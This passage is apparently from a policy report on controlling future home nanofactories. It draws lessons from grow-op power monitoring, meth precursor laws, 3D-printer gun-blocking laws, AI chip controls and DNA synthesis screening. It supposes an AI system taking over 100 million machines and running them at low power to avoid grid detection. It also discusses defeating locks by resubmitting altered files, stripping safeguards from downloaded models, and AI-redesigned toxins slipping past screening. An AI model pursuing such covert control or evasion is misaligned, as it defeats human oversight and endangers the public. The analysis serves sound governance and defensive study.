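Garis, Plecas and colleagues (2009) give a more direct measure in *Community Response to Marijuana Grow Operations*. Towns around Vancouver carried out about 2,800 inspections between 2004 and early 2009 and confirmed a growing operation in about 72% of them. The rate varied from 97% in Langley to 42% in Richmond and two smaller towns. Overall, inspectors found no operation in nearly 800 homes. These mistakes appear even in the figures of Garis, who was Surrey's fire chief and promoted the inspections.

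The teams also relied on tips from the public and checks of each property, and they would have done much worse with meter data alone. Electricity Forum's *High power rates can mean potential grow-ops* reports that about 10,000 addresses in Surrey had high power consumption. Inspectors confirmed roughly 1,040 growing operations over several years. Even if all of those operations had been at high-consumption addresses, about nine in ten of the 10,000 addresses would have had no confirmed operation.

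Inspections could also be expensive for residents. In Electricity Forum's *Innocent ratepayers caught in grow-op war*, a man in Mission complains that the town charged him $5,200 for a 15-minute visit.

Electricity records also missed some growers. The City of Surrey (2007) describes suspected operations that inspectors handed back to the police because their electricity use was low or normal. Nobody knows how many others went undetected, since the inspectors mostly visited homes already under suspicion.

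Garis and colleagues report that growers also adapted, with increasing numbers stealing electricity or moving to places without inspections. BC Hydro's *Marijuana grow-ops, safety and electrical theft* attributes most of the province's electricity theft to growers and says their heavy loads can make local transformers fail early. A utility could look for theft by comparing the power leaving a transformer with the total metered by the customers it supplies, but this would work best against a large, steady load.

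It is unclear how much the inspections reduced cannabis growing. Police files on production fell by 69% in Surrey between 2004 and 2008. They also fell by 67% across the Vancouver region and 65% in the rest of the province, although many places had no inspections for most of that time.

The owner of a nanofactory might not need to steal electricity. Phoenix describes a lightweight solar collector that would convert about half of the sunlight reaching it and generate as much energy as was used to make it within days. On his figures for desert sunlight, 20 square metres of these collectors would supply an average of about 2 kW, enough to make one copy of the nanofactory a month without grid power. Freitas (2006) expects homes to receive acetylene or propane through a pipe as feedstock, and an owner could use some of it to generate power. With a 40% efficient fuel cell, powering the production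 of one copy of Phoenix's machine would take about 240 kg of gas, which would show on the gas meter.

### How a threshold can fall

For about a decade, Sacramento's public electricity company, SMUD, searched its customers' records for the police. The digital rights group EFF, which helped to sue the company, says SMUD passed on more than 33,000 tips about homes with supposedly high use. The threshold for suspicion fell from 7,000 kWh a month in 2014 to 2,800 in 2023. One of the company's analysts admitted using 3,500 kWh in a month.

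The lower threshold is about 93 kWh a day, almost the same as British Columbia's. An average SMUD household could have made one copy of Phoenix's machine every month and stayed under the threshold. To catch that household, SMUD would have had to lower the threshold further and flag many more people with air conditioning or heat pumps.

EFF's *Asian American Liberation Network v. SMUD, et al* describes Alfonso Nguyen, who uses extra electricity because of a spinal injury. He says sheriff's deputies came to his home, accused him of growing cannabis, and threatened to arrest him when he asked for a warrant. He had never grown it. EFF also says more than 85% of the city's fines for growing cannabis went to owners of Asian descent, and that a police official removed non-Asian names from one of SMUD's lists. These are claims from one side of a lawsuit, but they show how officials might narrow a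 long list of heavy users when meter readings give them no good way to do it.

### What the law allows

American law limits this kind of search even when the technology works. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), police used a thermal imager to find that a garage roof and one wall of a home were unusually hot, and inferred that somebody was growing cannabis under lamps. The Seventh Circuit appeals court explained in *Naperville Smart Meter Awareness v. City of Naperville* (2018) that the Supreme Court treated this as a search because the imager, though it could not show people or activity inside, revealed details of the home that police could not otherwise have learned without going in. Such a search normally requires a warrant if the device is "not in general public use".

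The Seventh Circuit applied the same reasoning to electricity meters. The city of Naperville, Illinois, recorded residents' electricity use every 15 minutes, kept the data for up to three years, and gave them no way to opt out. The court held that this was a search because the readings could reveal when people slept or went out. The readings could also identify lamps for growing cannabis more reliably than a thermal imager could. The city argued that residents had chosen to share the data by buying electricity, but the court did not consider this a real choice.

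The court nevertheless found the search reasonable. The city's utility collected the data to run the grid, not to prosecute anyone, and promised not to give it to the police without a warrant or court order. The judges warned that they might decide differently if the city took readings more often or gave the police easier access. A programme that searched every meter for illegal nanofactories would be much harder to defend, since its purpose would be law enforcement.

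This protection could weaken as smart meters become more common, because it will be easier to argue that reading them is not a search. Kerr (2018), in *Public Utility's Recording of Home Energy Consumption Every 15 Minutes*, notes that the ruling applies at least until the meters come into general public use.

In the Sacramento case, by contrast, a California judge ordered SMUD in 2025 to stop its searches because they violated a state law on the privacy of electricity data, EFF reports. The judge found that regular requests for everybody's records, without any report of a crime, were not an investigation. But the judge dismissed a separate claim under the state constitution, so California's legislature could presumably allow such searches by changing the law, and it might well do so after a nanofactory attack.

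### If every home had a nanofactory

Cannabis growers stood out partly because most homes had no good reason to run banks of 1,000-watt lamps on timers. If most homes had a nanofactory, running one would not by itself be suspicious.

Suppose 100 million households had machines and 1% of them ran theirs at high power on a given day. Police looking for one attacker would have a million homes to consider, even if they knew the attacker was among them. Surrey's inspectors found cannabis on about three visits out of four, but police who searched all million homes would find the attacker in at most one.

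Examining the power trace more closely probably wouldn't reveal what a nanofactory was making. Phoenix's nanofactory design has more than 10¹⁷ active fabricators, which would use similar amounts of energy whether they were making part of a chair or part of a gun. The meter would record only their combined use, and a battery could smooth out any remaining pattern.

Power readings could be more useful as a check on a locked machine. If its records showed that it made 2 kg of clothing in a week, but it had used enough electricity to make 11 kg, the owner might have found a way around the lock. This check would require a separate meter on the nanofactory and a good estimate of the energy each product needs. An owner who had defeated the lock might also bypass the meter.

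Electricity use would be much more revealing if an AI system took over all 100 million machines and ran them at high power. At Phoenix's full speed they would need 18.7 terawatts, more than five times the world's average electricity generation, so they could not come close to producing 400,000 tonnes every three hours. Even at 2 kW each, they would add 200 gigawatts to the roughly 130 gigawatts those homes normally use. Grid operators would notice at once, although they would not know what the machines were making.

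Efficient machines would remove most of this protection. If they were 100 times as efficient as Phoenix's, an AI could run each one at 20 watts and add only 2 gigawatts to the country's electricity demand. Grid operators might mistake that for ordinary variation, but the machines could still make about 34,000 tonnes of products a day.

### What a central plant's power use would reveal

A central plant would be far easier to locate. On Phoenix's figures, one making 100 tonnes of goods a day would draw about 580 megawatts. Its operator would have to arrange that supply years in advance and could hardly connect to the grid in secret. CBS News' *SMUD discusses policies for large data centers* describes a public meeting the same Sacramento utility held about large customers while two possible data centres were still at the feasibility stage.

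The plant's electricity meter would be almost useless for detecting a small weapon, however. The plant would use 14 million kWh a day, and making 4 kg of weapons would take about 0.004% of that. Inspectors would have to go inside, examine the production records and compare the goods with the orders. A government could make such inspections a condition of the plant's licence, but searching 100 million homes this way would be neither practical nor lawful in the United States.

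Central production would also make a home machine more conspicuous. If households could not legally have nanofactories, any sign of one would be evidence of a crime, and police with other grounds for suspicion could use it to seek a warrant. This advantage depends on how much power the machine needs. A hidden copy of Phoenix's design running at full household power would be about as easy to find as a large cannabis operation, but a machine that used a hundredth as much energy could run unnoticed for years.

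## Which purchases, materials and design files could still be controlled

A nanofactory would need at least 9.4 kg of material to build a 9.4 kg copy of itself, even if it were efficient enough for its electricity use to go unnoticed. Authorities might therefore learn more from an owner's purchases than from the electricity meter. Governments already license sales of sensitive equipment, keep records of certain chemicals and restrict the transfer of some designs. Since 2022, the United States has also limited exports of the chips that run advanced AI. Home nanofactories would weaken some of these controls much more than others.

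### The machine

Sales licences work best when few companies make a machine and buyers can't use it to make another. In 2024, the United States began to require export licences for some advanced metal 3D printers. The owner of one can print many metal parts, but not the lasers and electronics that a second printer would need, so they have to buy each additional printer.

A nanofactory that could make all its own parts would end this kind of control. A careful supplier might turn away 999 of every 1,000 dangerous buyers, but the one who got through could make machines for the other 999. Licensing could still delay the first sales, and it would keep working for machines that can't copy themselves. The block-fed nanofactory can copy itself only with a supply of finished blocks, so the chokepoint would move to the plants that make those blocks.

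If only central plants had nanofactories, there would be no household sales to license. Guards would instead have to stop anyone from taking a machine or its design file out of a plant. A single theft could defeat this control if the thief had the feedstock and skill to start making copies.

### Feedstock

Phoenix leaves open which chemicals his nanofactory would use. Unless it needed exotic ones, the only elements required in bulk would be carbon and hydrogen. Propane is about 82% carbon by weight, so 11.5 kg of it, or about one and a third American barbecue cylinders, would contain enough carbon for one copy of the machine. No government could ration propane tightly enough to stop people from getting that much without leaving many unable to heat their homes.

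The machine would also assemble its products inside balloons, each holding about 3 litres of very pure inert gas. If argon were suitable, it would cost pennies per litre, and buying it would not look suspicious because welders use it every day.

Feedstock would be much easier to control if it had to be a complex, ultrapure chemical, but Phoenix doubts that a nanofactory would need one. He says such chemicals can cost thousands of dollars per gram. At $1,000 per gram, the material for one copy would cost $9.4 million, and the few companies that sold it would know their customers. But a nanofactory could use less pure feedstock, because its fabricators would grip each molecule mechanically and could reject any with the wrong shape. Small, simple molecules would be the easiest to sort.

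A manufacturer could build machines that accept only an unusual feedstock, as Freitas and Merkle proposed with their "vitamins". Inspectors could then compare how much feedstock a household bought with how much its machine had reported making. This comparison would be a better check than electricity use, because even a more efficient machine could not make 11 kg of products from 2 kg of feedstock.

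Tracking how much material each household uses would still miss small weapons. A household that used 10 kg a month could divert 100 grams and call it waste. Rationing would have a similar problem, since a monthly allowance of 10 kg would be enough to copy the whole machine if the owner made nothing else.

The owner of an unlocked nanofactory might eventually stop buying the special feedstock. Phoenix suggests that nanofactories could build compact, automated chemical plants to produce it. Controls on feedstock sales would then work only until somebody designed such a plant or redesigned the nanofactory to run on propane.

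### Scarce elements

Phoenix thinks each fabricator might need a few atoms of metal as a catalyst, which speeds up a reaction without being used up. His machine has about 2 × 10¹⁷ fabricators, counting spares. At three atoms each, they would need about 200 micrograms of a metal as heavy as platinum. One gram would supply 5,000 machines, so restricting sales of the metal would achieve almost nothing.

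Some weapons need much larger amounts of a rare material. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the form used in bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for a bomb, and obtaining that much would take at least 3.5 tonnes of natural uranium. Home production would weaken controls on centrifuges, but the uranium supply could still be controlled.

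Pathogens offer no comparable chokepoint. They consist mostly of carbon, hydrogen, oxygen, nitrogen and phosphorus, all of which have countless ordinary uses.

### What happened when the United States restricted methamphetamine ingredients

The usual recipes for making methamphetamine at home require ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also found in cold medicines. Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013), in *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, explain that making these two chemicals takes a complex, large-scale industrial process. The other ingredients are widely available and have many substitutes. Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which summarises reporting by The Oregonian, says only nine factories in the world made the two chemicals. Home producers therefore depended on a few factories, much as nanofactory owners would if they needed a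 special feedstock.

In mid-1995, the US government shut down major suppliers of the chemicals used to make methamphetamine. *The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) reports that the drug's price tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest fell by 55%. The study found no evidence that property or violent crime fell substantially.

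The shortage didn't last. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, hospital admissions and arrests were nearly back to theirs within eighteen.

Producers repeatedly found sources that the law did not cover. A 1988 law regulated the two chemicals as bulk powder but not as tablets. Later laws covered more tablets but exempted blister packs, so home producers turned to cold medicine sold in that packaging.

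Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of these medicines. They limited how much a customer could buy and required shops to keep the packets out of reach. Most also required identification, and many made shops record each buyer's name. Dobkin and colleagues compared states before and after their laws took effect, and estimated that the laws reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories, in homes and elsewhere, by 36%. Production capacity fell by only about a quarter because the laws had less effect on the largest laboratories. They found no clear change in methamphetamine use and no rise in its price after adjusting for purity.

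In 2010, Mississippi went further and required a prescription. Buyers had been evading the purchase limits by "smurfing", or sending groups of people to make many small purchases. Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker (2014), in *Are Prescription-only Precursor Control Laws a Prescription to Lower the Social Costs*, combined data from similar states to estimate what would have happened without the new law. Over the next two years, police in Mississippi seized 1,209 small laboratories, 65% fewer than the 3,500 expected without it. The law had no detectable effect on the price of methamphetamine. Each laboratory could make at most 200 doses in a batch, and about 80% of the methamphetamine that Americans used came from Mexico.

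The laws did reduce the fires, injuries and toxic waste that small laboratories cause. But Cunningham and colleagues estimated that these problems cost the country about $61 million in 2005, compared with $23 billion for all the harm from methamphetamine.

Large foreign producers eventually supplied the market more cheaply. *Methamphetamine Use and Emergency Department Utilization* cites government figures showing that domestic production fell by 56% between 2010 and 2015. From 2007 to 2015, the price of a pure gram of methamphetamine fell from $152 to $66, and average purity rose from 56% to 92%. Mexico had banned nearly all uses of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine in 2008, but producers there adopted a method that needs neither. A US drug enforcement official quoted in NewsNation's *DEA* says two Mexican cartels now make nearly all the methamphetamine sold in the United States.

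Some research is more favourable to these controls. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews twelve studies led by James Cunningham, who is not the Cunningham behind the Mississippi study. The studies link restrictions on drug ingredients to higher prices, lower purity and fewer hospital admissions, including for cocaine and heroin. But Giommoni finds that similar restrictions had quite different effects, and that the studies sometimes overlooked other explanations for sudden changes in the market.

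*The Identification of Precursor Regulation Impact on the Methamphetamine Market* examines the Czech Republic, where small producers had dominated. After new precursor restrictions, organised criminals and foreign nationals became more involved, while overall arrests did not clearly change. This resembles the American shift from many small producers to fewer large ones, although the Czech study presents regulation only as a possible cause.

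### How far the comparison holds

The experience with methamphetamine suggests that governments should control special feedstock at the factories that make it, before it reaches millions of households. The 1995 closures affected the whole market at once, while the retail limits required shops to monitor everyone who bought cold medicine.

Even a 65% reduction would be far too small for mass-casualty weapons. If feedstock limits prevented 65% of attempts in the earlier example of one capable attempt a year, the yearly chance of an unstopped attempt would fall from 63% to about 30%, still well above the 1% target. An attacker would also need to obtain feedstock only once, while a drug producer needs a regular supply.

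In other respects, feedstock might be easier to control than drug ingredients. Methamphetamine has many regular customers, so large producers have a strong reason to replace any ingredients that the police cut off. Few people want to buy weapons of mass murder, so suppliers would probably have less reason to replace lost feedstock. But if limits on feedstock also stopped people from making ordinary goods, a huge black market could develop, and attackers could buy from it too.

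A temporary shortage could also be more useful than it was in 1995, when a four-month shortage only delayed demand for methamphetamine. If somebody published a design for a new weapon, four months without feedstock might give defenders time to prepare.

### Design files

With an unlocked home machine, no supplier checks the design file before production starts. That leaves only stopping people from sharing or possessing the file, and neither is easy.

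Export law already treats some files much like physical goods. Under US rules, emailing controlled technical data abroad can count as an export, and so can showing it to a foreign national inside the United States. The rules generally exempt information that anyone can obtain, but they still cover online files that are ready to print a gun's frame or receiver, the part that holds the firing mechanism. Someone who posts a file anonymously may have less reason to obey these rules than a company with foreign customers does.

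American states have gone further for guns. In 2018, New Jersey banned people from downloading, buying or sharing instructions for printing them, as JURIST's *New Jersey governor signs gun control bill to prohibit 3D printed firearms* (2018) reports. A later bill that made possessing the instructions a crime too became law on 12 January 2026, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy.

According to the New Jersey Senate Law and Public Safety Committee's *Statement to Senate, No. 3894* (2025), an amended companion version of the bill would apply to people without a manufacturing licence who knowingly possess the instructions and intend to make a gun or gun part. BillTrack50's summary of the bill that became law lists the same two conditions, knowing possession and intent. NRA-ILA (2025), the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, nevertheless objects that the bill would punish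 people who possess the files unknowingly.

These conditions protect people who receive a file by accident, but they also limit the law, because police would usually have to find the file and then show what its owner planned to do with it. The law would be most useful when police already suspected somebody, because they could arrest that person before production began.

New Jersey's law may cover new designs, including those from an AI system, because it defines the forbidden instructions by what they can make, according to BillTrack50's summary. Software that searches for exact copies of known files would miss such designs.

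At least six states tightened their rules on 3D-printed guns in 2026. Homeland Security News Wire's *More States Restrict 3D-Printed Firearms* lists Colorado, Maine, New Jersey, New York, Virginia and Washington. Maine now requires serial numbers on privately made guns, and California has considered requiring printers to block gun files. Some opponents argue that restrictions on sharing files violate both free speech and the right to own guns, and gun rights groups have challenged several state laws in court.

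A ban on designs for mass-casualty weapons would probably attract less opposition than a ban on gun files. The file for an unlocked nanofactory would be harder to ban effectively, since many people would want it just to make cheap furniture or electronics. Possession might become so common that it would barely help police identify dangerous people.

### The AI system and the chips that run it

A company that runs an AI system can refuse a request to design a weapon, record the request and close the user's account. These controls would still work with home production as long as attackers need a company's system. They already fail when a capable model is available to download, because an attacker can run it privately and remove its restrictions.

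Governments can also control the chips that AI systems need. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print their finest features. The United States has used this concentration to restrict China's access to advanced chips, although it has changed the rules several times. Supporters point out that chips are physical objects that officials can count and track, whereas software is easy to copy.

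An unlocked nanofactory could make computers without the chip plants. The products of Phoenix's nanofactory could contain tiny computers that calculate by moving rods instead of switching transistors. He estimates that computers fitting into a cubic millimetre and using 2 watts would match the raw processing power of the Earth Simulator, the fastest computer in the world when he wrote. On his assumptions, they would be about six million times as efficient as a laptop processor of the time.

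The advantage over today's chips would be much smaller. The Earth Simulator could do about 40 trillion calculations a second, so Phoenix's version would do about 20 trillion per watt. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, does about 1.4 trillion per watt. The rod computers would therefore be about 14 times as efficient, or somewhat more, because the H100 figure is for less precise calculations. For AI governance, it matters more that a household could make these computers without buying any chips.

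An owner could run 24,000 of these miniature Earth Simulators at 48 kW, the limit for a household connection. Together they would take up about the space of a matchbox, though the cooling equipment would need far more. They could do 10²⁵ calculations in about four months; at 2 kW, the same work would take about eight years. The European Union presumes that an AI model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

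These figures are optimistic because they assume that the computers could work together without wasting any time. Even with these figures, one house could not train a model that competes with those of the largest companies, which use far more computing power. Running a finished model takes much less computing power than training one. At 2 kW, the household would have about as much raw computing power as 40 H100 chips, and a server with eight of these chips can run many large models. Home-made computers would therefore help someone use a stolen or freely available model long before they helped anyone train a leading one.

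A locked nanofactory could preserve some control if its controller limited the total computing power each household could make, though neighbours could still pool theirs. If only central plants had unlocked nanofactories, officials could watch those plants much as they now watch chip suppliers.

Chip controls may matter less by the time nanofactories exist if transformative AI arrives first, as it does in most of Snodin's scenarios for nanotechnology by 2040. If the controls still mattered, a country without access to advanced chips could get around them with one unlocked nanofactory, a design for the computers and enough feedstock, instead of smuggling in thousands of chips.

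## Whether built-in restrictions hold: 3D printers and DNA synthesizers

A locked nanofactory would have to recognise dangerous designs and prevent its owner from disabling the check. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that may eventually require similar restrictions on 3D printers, to block the printing of guns. Several governments also want benchtop DNA synthesizers to block dangerous sequences.

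### Why lawmakers are looking at printers

Privately made guns without serial numbers, often called ghost guns, are hard for police to trace. *In California and New York, a push to take aim at guns*, an Associated Press story in the Los Angeles Times, gives the usual evidence that they are spreading. Police sent federal authorities about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023, about 17 times as many. The Justice Department report behind these figures doesn't give the number that came from 3D printers. Many ghost guns come from kits of parts, and some of the increase may only be due to police getting better at identifying and submitting them.

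The one figure for printed guns alone comes from the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026), an analysis of the state's printer bill. It quotes the bill's author as saying that recoveries of printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024. Her source is Everytown for Gun Safety, the campaign group that sponsored the bill. The figure comes without a starting number, so it could mean a rise from 10 guns to 110 or from 1,000 to 11,000. She also mentions a raid in Santa Rosa in which police seized three printers and 167 guns. But 150 of those guns had obliterated serial numbers, which suggests that most of the guns came from ordinary factories.

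Counts of printed guns may improve, because New York now requires its police to report the ones they recover, according to *As California Debates AB 2047, New York's Law Targeting 3D Printed Guns*, an article in the trade publication 3DPrint.com.

### What New York's law requires

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law on 27 May 2026. The New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026), the published text of one part of the law, requires that a printer not start any job until software has checked the file and found that it would not produce a gun or an illegal gun part. Illegal parts include unfinished frames and receivers, other major components, and devices that turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. The law's definition of "printer" also covers computer-controlled machines that carve objects out of solid material.

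New York may keep a library of gun files, including scans of guns that police have seized. The Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns* describes software that would compare each submitted design with known gun parts and reject any that were too similar. Printer manufacturers and approved experts could use the library to develop this software. The state would therefore have to keep the library from leaking.

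None of this applies yet. State agencies first have 90 days to convene experts in 3D printing, AI, digital security, firearms regulation and public safety. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards, and officials have nine months after that to issue rules. The New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), which contains the sales ban, gives sellers one more year. If every step takes its full time, the ban will start about three years after the law takes effect, which is why news reports give 2029 as the starting date.

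It could also start much later. If the experts decide that blocking technology isn't feasible, officials don't have to issue any rules until the experts change their minds, and the law sets no deadline for that.

Once the ban applies, the attorney general can ask a court to stop illegal sales, and gun industry members who break the law face a penalty of $5,000 per product. A gunsmith with both state and federal licences can buy an unrestricted printer only after the attorney general has checked the licences and authorised the sale in writing. This resembles Phoenix and Treder's idea that a controller might release medical tools only at a doctor's request, except that New York would control who can buy the machine instead of who can use a particular design.

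### What California and Washington decided

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed AB 2047 on 26 September 2026, one of ten gun bills listed in *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026). The final law is much weaker than the version legislators debated in June. It depends on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards but has no obligation to write one for blocking the printing of guns.

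*California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026), also from 3DPrint.com, reports that from July 2027 the state's Department of Justice must check every three months whether ASTM has published a standard. If it has, and the department decides that the standard shows the technology to be feasible, the department has two years to issue guidance or regulations. The sales ban follows a year later. The ban could therefore take effect by mid-2030 if a standard is ready for the first check, or by mid-2032 if one arrives just before July 2029. If ASTM has published nothing by July 2029, the department can stop checking, and the ban may never take effect.

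The June version would have required manufacturers to test their printers and certify each model to the state, and would have made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns. CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) includes the official digests of successive versions, and the final digest lists no such crime. The department may now choose whether to introduce certification.

Washington considered two separate bills, and Governor Bob Ferguson signed one of them, HB 2320, on 24 March 2026, according to the Washington Governor's Office's *Bill actions*. The Seattle Medium's *Gov. Ferguson Signs Bill Targeting 3D-Printed 'Ghost Guns'* (2026) says that it regulates both the manufacture of guns outside legal channels and the digital files used to make them. It does not regulate the printers themselves. Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill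 Stalls* says the bill focuses on intent and is likely to have little effect on ordinary users.

The other bill, HB 2321, would have required blocking technology in every printer sold in the state from July 2027. BillTrack50 lists it as dead on 12 March.

### How well software can recognise a gun part

The simplest check looks for exact copies of known files by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file. Any change to a file changes its hash. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* describes hashing as the industry's usual method, but hashing did no better than chance in the university's test.

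Other methods examine the shape that a file describes. In an early attempt, *Image Dataset for Visual Objects Classification in 3D Printing*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) turned digital models of ten classes of object, including guns, into 61,340 flat images of 28 by 28 pixels. A neural network trained on these images classified guns with 98.16% accuracy.

Columbia compared three newer detectors on files that they had not seen before. One measured geometric features, another classified flat images of the object, and the third classified a cloud of points on its surface. The university scored them by the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen gun file as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one:

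| Detector | Score (1 is perfect, 0.5 is a coin toss) | Time per file |
|---|---:|---:|
| Geometric features | 0.999998 | 107 ms |
| Flat images | 0.9989 | 119 ms |
| Cloud of points | 0.9938 | 46 ms |
| Hashing | 0.50 | 1 ms |

The geometric detector raised no false alarms on 1,000 harmless models and missed only two of about 4,000 weapon files. Adversaries in the test tried to fool the detectors, but none pushed any of the three shape-based methods below about 99%. This is strong evidence against the claim that software can't recognise a printed gun part at all. Physna, which sells similar technology, told the Associated Press that geometric search was ready for the job.

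The results are weaker evidence of how often such a detector would block ordinary users' harmless jobs. The Associated Press cites an estimate of more than 3 million 3D printers worldwide. Suppose each runs one harmless job a day. If software wrongly blocked 1.84% of those jobs, the error rate in the 2018 study, it would stop about 55,000 a day. Columbia's best detector would do far better, but even a perfect record on 1,000 models is consistent with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3%, or 9,000 wrongly blocked jobs a day.

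Much also depends on which harmless objects people print. Rory Mir of the EFF told the Associated Press that a detector might mistake a pipe for a gun part, or an S-shaped wall hanger for a device that converts a gun to automatic fire. TechRadar's *California will force 3D printer makers to block firearm printing* adds brackets and levers to the list. Michael Weinberg, a lawyer who writes about 3D printing, argues more generally in an article by 3D Printing Industry that shape alone may not identify a gun part, because so many mechanical parts look alike. If he is right, better software would not remove all of these errors.

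Misses are a greater concern for nanofactories. Two in 4,000 is a miss rate of 0.05%, but New York's law requires the printer only to refuse a suspicious job, not to report it, so someone whose file was refused could change it and try again. If each changed file had an independent 0.05% chance of passing, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries would be about 39%. A skilled person, or an AI system that learned from each refusal, would presumably do better. For this reason, Phoenix and Treder's locked nanofactory would report attempts to tamper with it.

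### Blocking known dangers or allowing known designs

The printer laws let people make anything that the software does not recognise as a gun. Phoenix and Treder proposed the reverse, a machine that makes only what somebody has approved. New York's printers might make an unfamiliar weapon because it resembled nothing in the library, but Phoenix and Treder's machine would not make it because nobody had approved it.

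Approving designs in advance also allows more time to check them. A printer's owner expects an answer in a fraction of a second, while a central library could spend weeks on a risky design and have people review it. But every harmless new design would have to wait too. People who print their own spare parts and toys would probably not accept that, and no American state has asked them to. The delay might be easier to justify for a nanofactory that could make weapons far worse than a gun.

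Either approach means somebody examines what people make. The Associated Press reports Mir's concern that sending files to an AI system online would expose artistic and commercial designs. Fabbaloo notes that some manufacturers are legally required to work offline because their designs are so sensitive. Mir also expects detection software to block lawful speech, and the National Rifle Association argues that Americans have a constitutional right to make guns and that such laws restrict only the responsible ones. An approved catalogue for nanofactories would strengthen the privacy and speech objections because it would cover every household product.

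### Whether the owner can get round the check

Even a detector that recognised every gun file would be useless if the owner could switch it off. California's June bill would have set acceptable rates for false alarms and misses, and a separate standard for how well the system resisted evasion. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill did not allow the state to demand perfection on either.

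Software called a slicer normally turns a design into a long list of movements for the 3D printer. The EFF gives the example of a simple rectangular part that needed 173,490 lines of instructions. The bill described two main places to put the check. Either the printer would examine those instructions, or the slicer would examine the original design and the printer would accept jobs only from that slicer.

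Checking the original design is easier because it specifies the object's shape explicitly, but the printer must then reject instructions from any other source. This resembles the signed files in Phoenix and Treder's plan. It would also prevent people from using the slicers they prefer, many of which are open-source programs that anyone may modify. California's bill asked officials to consider designs compatible with open-source printers, as long as they resisted tampering equally well.

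State bills on 3D printers differ widely in how much resistance to circumvention they require. Only the Washington State Legislature's *HB 2321*, which failed, would have required a system to prevent "a user with significant technical skill" from bypassing it. The June version of California's bill called for a substantial reduction in foreseeable bypass attempts. New York has left the standard to its experts, who must recommend safeguards to "reduce the risk" of circumvention.

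There is good reason to doubt that a cheap consumer machine could meet Washington's standard, because its owner has it at home and can take as long as they like to get around the restrictions. People have already bypassed manufacturers' restrictions on phones, games consoles and paper printers. Bill Decker, chair of the Association of 3D Printing, told the Associated Press that his organisation supports the New York and California measures but that "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print somewhere else. EFF also expects people to evade detection by altering files, although Columbia's results suggest that simple alterations may fail more often than critics assume.

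The new laws also do not cover existing printers. TechRadar reports that Californians who already own one may keep using it without installing anything. A person who wants to print a gun in 2032 may therefore only need an old printer. Nanofactories could avoid this problem if the first ones sold already had locks.

Even a weak lock could be worth having on a 3D printer. It might stop a curious teenager or someone acting on impulse, and a reduction in gun crime would count as a success even if the lock didn't stop determined criminals. The same lock would be a failure on a machine that could make weapons of mass destruction, because the people it didn't stop would be the most dangerous ones.

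### DNA from a supplier and DNA from a machine

DNA synthesis allows a direct comparison between central plants and local machines. Most laboratories order DNA from specialised companies. The customer sends a sequence, written in the four letters for DNA's chemical units, and the company makes and ships the strand. Many companies first compare the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to do both.

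In a test of these checks made public in 2024, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had the FBI's approval, sent 38 suppliers disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous influenza virus, and 36 of them shipped the DNA. The fragments were harmless by themselves, but the result shows that central production does not guarantee careful screening.

AI may make dangerous sequences harder to recognise. A team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins and other harmful proteins so that screening software often missed them. The researchers worked entirely on computers. After developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the redesigned sequences that seemed most likely to work.

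A 3% miss rate is about 60 times the rate for Columbia's best gun detector, although the two tests are too different for a close comparison. DNA is probably harder to screen than gun parts, because many different sequences can do the same job, while a gun barrel has to be a tube of roughly the right size. Nanofactory products could be like either. A drone would have a recognisable shape, but a microscopic device built from unfamiliar parts might have to be simulated before anyone could tell what it did.

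A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no supplier sees an order for the finished strand. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological risks, studied these machines in a 2023 report, *Benchtop DNA Synthesis Devices*. The machines then on sale made short strands, which took skill to join into longer ones. The organisation expected machines within two to five years that could make strands of 5,000 to 7,000 letters, which would remove much of that difficulty. It recommended that manufacturers check who buys the machines and that every sequence be screened before a machine makes it.

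The screening could run on the machine or on the manufacturer's computers. An offline machine needs its own list of dangerous sequences, which goes out of date unless somebody updates it. If the machine sends each sequence to the manufacturer, the list is easy to update, but a drug company may not want outsiders to see its research. SecureDNA, a free screening service, reduces this concern by encrypting each sequence before comparing it with its database. A similar method might answer part of Mir's objection to online checks of printer files, although comparing shapes is a different problem from matching strings of letters.

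Manufacturers can also control many benchtop machines through the chemical kits that customers have to keep buying. A company that became suspicious of a customer could stop selling them the kits. It would not have this control over an unlocked nanofactory that ran on propane.

### How governments treat benchtop synthesizers

The United States has relied on conditions on research funding instead of a general ban. Under a 2024 White House framework, scientists with federal grants were to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, only from companies that followed the framework's screening rules. In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order giving officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, but they missed the deadline. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for federally funded institutions to use only suppliers and synthesis tools with robust screening.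 It also called for enforcement, because the earlier system depended on companies' own statements that they complied.

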